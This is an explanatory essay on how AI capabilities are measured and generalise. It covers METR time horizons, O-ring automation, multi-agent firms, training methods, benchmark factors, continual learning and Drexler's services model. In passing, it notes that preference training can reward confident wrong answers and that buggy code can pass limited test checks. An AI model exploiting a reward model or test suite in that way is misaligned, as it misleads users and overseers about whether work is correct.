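METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same rate over the whole period, but faster growth recently, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

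| Program | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

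The last row surprised Cotra (2026), who now works at METR and wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a work year in about 20 months.

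However, few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The original paper found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that the original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If programs had a constant chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% one. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a program, which fits with GPT-5 always solving some tasks and never solving others.

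METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Extending the same kind of curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This rough estimate suggests that the 99% horizon trails the 50% one by about eight doublings. If both grow equally fast, as METR expects, the lag is roughly two and a half years at the latest pace. The trend at higher reliability may be less regular than METR expects. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, describes the 80% trend as a stall after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

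Many objections to the time horizon concern how it is measured. METR's January suite had 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The best programs could already do most of the suite. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, METR's David Rein warned readers not to put much weight on the exact figure for Opus 4.6. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR revised the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

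The growth rate of time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Human time may also be an inconsistent measure of how hard tasks are for programs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for programs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

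A bigger worry is that the horizon may not predict anything outside the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, and that AI companies train their models heavily on the same kinds of work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its human times correspond to a new hire with little background knowledge rather than someone who knows the project. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although Newsroom America adds that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

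Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. An extrapolation of METR's results gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found on its own staff's tasks, which would make OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a general capability index, not measured in METR's own tests, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a program would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, impossible tasks alone can't explain a factor of 133, and the gap is consistent with METR's finding that programs do worse on messy work. The time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress, but a week-long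 horizon doesn't mean a program can replace an employee for a week.

### One weak step

Long tasks are risky because one mistake can ruin all the good work around it. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the type of rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In his theory the qualities of the tasks multiply, so ten tasks done at 95% quality give a product at about 60%. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas applies the theory to single jobs.

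The shortage of builders in the task model was a problem of quantity, but the O-ring formula is about quality, and a second faulty seal doesn't make up for the first. The formula shares a weakness with the arithmetic of compounding errors, which is that it leaves out repair. It therefore suits a rocket launch better than a newspaper article, whose mistakes an editor can fix.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. Suppose someone spends ten hours on each of four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and the value of the whole is the four qualities multiplied together. If each quality starts at 1, the value of the whole is also 1. When a program takes over one task, the worker can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three, which raises their qualities to 1.33 each, or 2.37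 multiplied together. The value of the whole then rises by 42% if the program does its task 60% as well as the worker did, but falls by 29% if it does the task only 30% as well.

The required quality rises as the program takes over more of the job. In this example, quality must be at least 0.42 for the first task to be worth handing over, 0.59 for the second and 1 for the third. The last task would require a quality of 4, because by then the worker spends all 40 hours on it. A firm might accept lower quality, though, to save the wage. A program can therefore be useful long before it matches people, but it may need to be far better than they once were to replace them completely.

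Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise a worker's income because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. They think the usual indices of jobs' exposure to AI overstate how many workers it will displace, because the indices average over tasks and ignore the bottlenecks. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even if the program improves smoothly. One reason might be that a person who hands over five consecutive steps has to brief the program and check its work only once. This fits the finding in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) that the steps AI carries out tend to come in chains, and that AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered.

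### From tasks to firms

Most work happens in organisations, where people specialise and pass work to one another. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates two abilities a program would need there. Competence is how well it does the tasks, and coordination is how well it works with others. In the paper's model, competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the gains from dividing up the work.

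In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two tasks. That is 1.8 for a coder or writer working alone, and 5 for a firm with equal numbers of both. A program that scores 3 on both tasks has a competence of 3, which is higher than any one person's but lower than the mixed firm's. Adding copies of the program wouldn't help, because every copy has the same scores. Comparing a program with individual people can therefore set the bar too low.

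For a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination k, the example gives:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net cost of working together, which keeps rising with size as long as k is below 1. Output per worker is highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − k) − 1. That is 6 workers for k = 0.75, the value for the coders and writers, and it rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. If k exceeds 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and a single AI firm can take over any large enough market. Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they don't offer their scenarios as forecasts.

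Copies of one program might coordinate much better than people do, because they can hand over their entire working state instead of a summary and needn't compete for promotion. So far, though, they coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because of misunderstandings, lost context and faulty checking. In other tests, adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. OpenAI researchers found that agents trained to work together easily fall into working alone.

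Improvements in task skills and coordination also affect employment differently. In one version of the example, the program's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, and a firm gradually replaces its human specialists. In another, its coordination improves while its task skills stay the same. Near k = 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and the number of specialists employed drops from twelve to zero at once. This happens well before k reaches 1, so sudden changes could come before the threshold for giant firms as well as at it.

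Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination helps explain why rapid progress on tasks has had little effect on the economy so far. That is plausible, but a transformative program probably wouldn't need to pass k = 1. Human organisations are below that threshold in the model, yet they carried out the Industrial Revolution. Small firms of highly competent copies could trade with one another as human firms do. It would be a more serious problem if copies coordinated so badly that a person had to inspect every handover, because the time people spent checking would then limit output, as it does when they delegate a single task.

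## How one program learns many kinds of work

Developers train one set of weights on a huge mixture of material, rather than on law, then accounting, then biology. Most of the program's breadth comes from that mixture. Further training makes the program useful for carrying out requests. A running copy can fill some of the remaining gaps by reading documents and keeping notes. None of these steps does much to replace what people learn from months in a particular job.

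### Predicting text

In the first stage, called pretraining, the program goes through text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the program's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Code works the same way, and developers can cut images into small pieces and feed them in alongside the text. Nobody has to label any of this material, so there can be trillions of tokens of it. Predicting the next token can require knowledge of many subjects. Predicting the last line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting the diagnosis at the end of a case report takes some medicine.

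The variety of the text matters as well as the amount. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from fan fiction or something similar. Models trained on such a narrow range of text, he said, didn't get much better at other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and did generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, without having seen that exact problem.

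GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It could often do a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no change to its weights. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato extended the approach to actions by treating button presses and robot-arm movements as tokens to predict. One set of 1.2 billion weights captioned images, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of 604 tasks. Gato learned most of its games and control tasks by imitating specialised systems, so it showed that one set of weights could hold many unrelated skills but gave much less evidence that the skills helped one another. After Gato, developers mostly built on large language models, adding images, sound and tool use.

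Pretraining covers what people write down, and they write down some kinds of work much more than others. The web has plenty of tax advice but few recordings of someone clicking through a tax return. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave this lack of data as one reason to expect AI to improve slowly at using computers. A model that has only been pretrained is also awkward to use, because it continues a text instead of carrying out a request. Given an exam question, it may write another question instead of an answer.

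### Following instructions and practising

To get a program that does what users ask, developers first train it on examples of requests with good answers. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the program practises writing answers that this "reward model" scores highly. In the standard version, training maximises the average of

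reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly training discourages the program from drifting away from what it learned earlier. This stage makes the knowledge from pretraining available to anyone who can describe a task, including tasks without a single right answer. Its weakness is that it rewards whatever people tend to prefer, and a confident wrong answer can look better than a hesitant right one.

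Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check. The program gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. It tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. It can therefore find methods that nobody demonstrated, and it practices carrying out long sequences of steps. But the method needs problems whose answers a computer can check, and even then the check may be unreliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that buggy code can pass a limited set of tests, while sound code can fail because of its formatting.

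### Learning within a session

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but a copy can still learn from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. The window can hold around a million tokens, so a user can include a company's handbook or fifty past reports. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model. When the session ended, the model lost all it had learned about his taste.

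Tools fill a different kind of gap. A program that is unreliable at arithmetic can run a calculation in code, and one that doesn't know this morning's news can search for it. Notes let a copy carry information from one session to the next, but they are usually summaries, which leave things out. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study in which 60% of facts disappeared when software compressed a program's context. Patel says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard on, because its summary didn't include the reason for it.

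### Whether practice carries over

Since a computer can check only some kinds of work, learning many kinds depends heavily on transfer, where training on one task improves performance on another. Training on one task can also worsen performance on another, which is called interference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured both in a small open model with 4 billion weights. They kept the training method the same and varied only the 5,000 practice questions and the type of reward. For the two conversation tests, another language model judged how often the answers beat those of a reference model.

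| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths, half chat, with a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat first, then maths | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
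| Imitating 5,000 chat examples | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |

Maths practice raised code scores by 24 points, although the maths questions included almost no programming. Chat practice used no reference answers, yet it improved maths nearly as much as maths practice did. Maths practice transferred only partly to conversation. It produced 45% of the gain from chat practice on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, or 43% and 59% for a model twice the size. More checkable questions didn't seem to help, since a model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored about the same on conversation.

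Some of this transfer probably comes from bringing out abilities the model already had. Just 1,000 chat questions raised the code score as much as 5,000 did. The larger model's code score started at 32.9, far below the smaller one's 58.5, and rose to 90.2 after chat practice. It's unlikely that the larger model had less programming ability to begin with. In maths, Yin and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, rather than just tidier answers. If practice mostly brings out abilities gained in pretraining, it will help less with work that people rarely write about.

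The last two rows of the table show interference. When maths practice followed chat practice, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though the Arena-Hard score didn't fall. When questions from a wider range of subjects replaced the maths, the drop was less than one point. Imitating chat examples did much more damage, lowering the maths score by 25 points. Mixing the subjects from the start looks safer. The half-and-half model was trained on only 2,500 chat questions, yet it did better on AlpacaEval than a model trained on 3,000 chat questions alone, which scored 46.4. The mixed model also had twice as many training steps, so this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing.

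Other experiments find transfer between related skills, but not equally in both directions. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* trained small models to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on maths made them better at picking code, but training on code barely helped with maths. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks raised the scores of a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside tests. On one test of projects that take many hours, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. All six tests involved coding or similar computer work, so this is evidence of transfer within one kind of work.

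Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. He expects training on many kinds of task to help reinforcement learning generalize, as training on the wider web did for GPT-2. But he still has a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

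Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks AI companies' behavior is evidence against this optimism. He notes that they pay a whole industry to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel. If the programs were about to learn such things on the job, he argues, building the skills in beforehand would be pointless. Patel accepts the objection that, for common tools like Excel, teaching the skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

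In the experiments, practice on checkable work clearly improved some work that is hard to grade, but by less than direct practice did. The hard-to-grade work in Yin and colleagues' study was also fairly easy by office standards, since a judge can compare two short answers within seconds. The study didn't cover long tasks or models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

### Whether there is one general ability

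If a single general ability lay behind everything a program does, developers could improve that ability and expect every kind of work to improve with it. The idea comes from human intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a common factor called g. The simplest version for AI is:

score on a test = (weight for that test) × (general ability) + remainder

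At the other extreme, every benchmark, or standard test, would measure an unrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. It is clearly wrong, because benchmark scores rise and fall together:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes work by Ilić and Gignac, who reduced a leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 distinct ones and found an "Artificial General Ability" factor. It accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.
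- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor behind 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, and a first component that covered 90% of the variation on five of them. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models.

The unexplained variation in scores is larger than these percentages make it sound. If a factor explains 75% of the variance, the part of the scores it leaves unexplained has a standard deviation half as large as that of the original scores (√0.25 = 0.5). At 90%, it is still about a third as large. Two models with the same general ability can therefore differ noticeably on a particular test.

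Some of what the common factor doesn't explain has an obvious cause. After removing that factor, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that scores on a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test were still correlated, because the knowledge test includes mathematical questions. It also found a negative correlation between a common-sense test and a test of resisting popular misconceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard knowledge test. Epoch AI has also found a second, smaller dimension, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score high on it. These models do relatively well at working as agents and relatively badly at vision.

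A common factor is also weaker evidence for general ability than it looks. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have usually had more computing power and better data for nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also warns that the tests overlap. Training experiments like Yin and colleagues' are better evidence because they change one thing at a time.

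The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the common factor to put models on one scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, most of which only some models have taken. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty would score 88%, and one 40 points above would score 98%, where the benchmark is nearly useless for comparing models. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. If models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so Epoch AI can compare A with C even though they have no test in common. *A Rosetta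 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, also uses it to forecast progress and look for sudden accelerations.

The index is built on the assumption that there is only one general ability, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Epoch AI calls a single number "over-simplified" but points out that the resulting rankings are plausible. The assumption works less well when the scale includes people, because some tests that are trivial for humans are hard for models. A rise in the index is good evidence that models are getting better at the sort of thing benchmarks measure, but much weaker evidence that they are getting better at work no benchmark covers.

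### A profile in ten domains

A profile of scores across different abilities shows gaps that a single number hides. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its profile covers ten domains worth ten points each, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. It leaves out physical abilities and senses such as smell and touch.

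| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now old, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a leading model from the same table.

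Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Under them, a system that can't retain anything new between sessions loses only ten points out of a hundred, though it would be odd to call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes replacing the simple average. The harmonic mean, which the task model uses for total output when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, gives GPT-5 a score of zero because it scores zero in one domain, memory storage. If that domain rose to 1 out of 10, the harmonic mean would be 37%, and at 5 out of 10 it would be 53%. The simple average would rise by only four points between those two levels.

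Neither average is right for predicting economic effects, because the domains are abilities, not jobs. A system that scores zero for storage can still produce output, since it can often reread instead of remembering. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the ten domains measure the breadth of a system's abilities, not whether those abilities carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The profile does show clearly how uneven progress was. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while long-term memory didn't improve.

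### Learning a particular job

Patel's case against expecting transformative AI soon also centres on long-term memory. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at short, self-contained tasks such as picking good clips from a transcript. An employee who started at that level would improve, but the models didn't, however much feedback he gave them. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions on what went wrong.

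He concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Jobs that people can do from home earn about 46% of American wages, so a quarter of that work is roughly 12% of wages. Under the task model's labour-only formula with an elasticity of 0.5, making that work free would raise output by at most 13%, or 28% if the workers moved to other tasks. That would be very valuable, but far smaller than an industrial revolution.

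In December Patel added an example from a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and the researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. In Patel's view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks without anyone building a pipeline for each one.

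Amodei replied to this kind of argument that broad training already gives a model far more knowledge than any employee has, which may make up for a lot of experience. He also estimated that a million tokens of context equals days or weeks of human learning. He thought the two together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least produce trillions of dollars in revenue. His best example is programming, where few of Anthropic's engineers complain that Claude is new to the company, because it can read the whole codebase. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to remember is stored in files.

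The disagreement is partly about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge exists in writing. A codebase records most of what a programmer needs, but a video editor's sense of what the audience will enjoy may not exist in any document. The length of the context window also matters. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant material a day, a million-token window would fill up in 33 days, and six months of work would need nearly four million tokens. Amodei regards longer windows as an engineering problem. Patel said users find that models get worse when their windows are very full.

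Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast that people probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. Programs need many more examples and are worse at judging their own results, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought that ordinary extra training would fix Patel's podcast problem, and that programs had other, more serious weaknesses for most useful tasks. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, agreed with Patel that learning on the job mattered, but put even odds on it by the end of 2028 instead of Patel's 2032. He expected AI programmers to speed up the research.

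### Continual learning in late 2026

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means improving from experience while keeping earlier skills. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicts that someone will solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By the end of the year there were useful partial methods, but the evidence doesn't show a program that learns a job as a person does.

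The most practical method is to improve the program's notes without changing its weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes and longer contexts will become quite useful without any theoretical breakthrough. Tablan and colleagues tested notes on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the program wrote a short rule for handling that situation. Over four attempts at each task, the success rate was 1.6 times the baseline when the program learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct solution after a failure. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved from 25% to 40% when it saw correct solutions after failures. Programs also benefited from notes written by a different model.

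These gains are large, but every program attempted the same tasks four times. Remembering a solution is useful at a bank, where many customers have the same problem, though it's easier than applying a lesson to a new problem. The researchers also work for a company that sells the memory system.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupational roles. Each task has five assignments in a row. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, gets the result through a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use earlier work, and a program has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 48% of the assignments and finished all five in 23%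 of the tasks.

That 23% is weaker evidence of a learning problem than it seems. A worker who had no difficulty learning and passed each assignment 75% of the time would pass all five only 24% of the time (0.75^5). Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments and between 66% and 85% of the later ones it reached, with no steady decline. The later assignments also had longer checklists. The exam's developers acknowledge that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a comparison with the program's notes wiped before each task, which they didn't run.

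The automatic grader is another problem. It agreed with people on 97% of checklist items, but a submission has to satisfy every item, and the checklists average 27 items. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the grader would differ from people on at least one item in more than half of the submissions. The exam still shows that the software around the model matters a great deal. When two agent programs used the same six models and both got feedback and a second try, one averaged 28% and the other 17%.

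The other main route is retraining. A company could add records of its program's successful work to the training data for next month's version. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but doesn't count it as continual learning. For economic purposes, the label matters less than whether the program learns in time. Monthly updates would be fine for learning a new tax law, but too slow for a copy that has to learn from a client's complaint within days.

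Updating a neural network's weights more often runs into catastrophic interference, which researchers demonstrated in 1989. When a network learns one thing after another, the later lessons can overwrite the earlier ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. NVIDIA reports promising results with test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights to store what it is reading, but only with models of 3 billion weights.

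In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks their paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model looked through its own mistakes in mathematics and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from answers that ran out of space. It weakened that pattern and scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. It's remarkable that a model can do this, but fixing a general fault is a different problem from learning one client's preferences and keeping them for a year without losing anything else.

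How developers solve continual learning also affects whether a transformative program would remain a single program. Patel expects copies to work in different jobs and pool what they learn, so that one AI would be learning every job at once. He also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth copy doing consulting work will rarely see anything new. Pooling lessons from thousands of jobs in one set of weights would risk large-scale interference. Notes mostly avoid that risk, because a copy working for a dentist doesn't need to load notes about shipping insurance. If notes aren't enough and each job needs its own altered weights, the result would be many specialised programs derived from the same original.

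## One broad program compared with many narrow systems

A large enough collection of narrow systems could do everything a broad program does. Firms already buy much of their software this way, with one product for payroll and another for planning deliveries. But a collection can't help with a task nobody has built a system for. The best-known proposal for reaching general capability through narrow systems would have AI build the missing ones.

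### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler called the idea Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Drexler started from how people already make AI systems. Developers choose a problem, gather data, pick a training method and test the result. Each of these steps is a task, so if AI gradually takes over human tasks in general, it will take over these as well. An automated development service could then interpret a customer's request, ask about anything unclear, train and test a system, and upgrade it in response to feedback. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler's slides for a workshop, states the claim as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

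A service can perform a narrow task and still draw on broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve a translation system, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler saw no reason to give it the ability to develop new AI. A separate developer could also pool the experience of every system in use, such as the millions of miles a fleet of self-driving cars covers in a day.

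In a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, because assembling a system from parts takes less computing power. But he expected integrated systems to replace services gradually, one task after another. His evidence came from deep learning in computer vision and language, where systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had beaten designs whose structure people had worked out. Drexler replied that the integrated system only looks simpler because its complexity is hidden inside an opaque box.

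In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little training data, and past cases may not resemble new ones. A general reasoner might be able to make these predictions, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. The same objection applies to the service that builds other services. It would need substantial knowledge of tax to build a working tax adviser, and of nearly everything else customers ask for.

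### One base, many services

Another reader of Shah's summary suggested a middle course. A text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator could share one language model, and each could send back its errors to improve the shared model. Commercial AI developed roughly along these lines. OpenAI published GPT-2 the month after Drexler's report, and within a few years most developers had stopped training a new system from scratch for each language task. They instead adapted a foundation model, a large model with broad training, through a little more training or written instructions alone.

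If every task needs its own system, automation spreads one task at a time, starting with whatever is cheapest to automate. With a foundation model, most of the expense comes before the first task, and each later task costs little. Automation can therefore reach many tasks at once, but only a few firms can afford to build the model. *How Lumpy AI Services?* notes that Marx and Engels expected one main monopolist to dominate each industry. Foundation models move AI some way towards that, although thousands of firms can still build specialised products on top of them.

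When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he admitted that he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. Language models had also weakened his argument that a single broad system must be more complicated than a collection of specialised ones. But he thought his general picture still held, because a general model is easy to turn into a specialised one and customers mostly want particular jobs done.

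BloombergGPT is the usual cautionary tale about specialising too early. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion weights from scratch, and about half of its training text came from finance. GPT-4 came out the same month as BloombergGPT and soon beat it on most of the financial tests that researchers gave to both, though OpenAI hadn't built GPT-4 for finance. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) describes a similar shift in political science. When researchers built ConfliBERT, a model for texts about conflict, the best general alternative had trained on only about 3.3 billion tokens. Newer general models have trained on far more text, including much of the specialist vocabulary, so the guide predicts that adapting the latest one will increasingly be good enough.

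### Contests between general and specialised systems

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared a general model, o1, with a specialised version, o1-ioi, and a later general model, o3. The specialised model had extra training in programming and used a strategy that people had designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Following this strategy, it split each problem into its scored parts, wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part, grouped the ones that behaved alike and chose 50 to submit. The later model wrote about 1,000 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

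| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1 with extra programming practice | 1807 | – |
| The same, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

All the specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, while moving from o1 to o3 raised it by 1,051. During training, o3 learned some of the tricks that people had designed for o1-ioi. It often wrote a slow, simple solution and used it to check a faster one. The comparison shows how quickly a specialised system can fall behind the next general one, but it doesn't show that hand-built strategies are useless, because o3 also had much more training.

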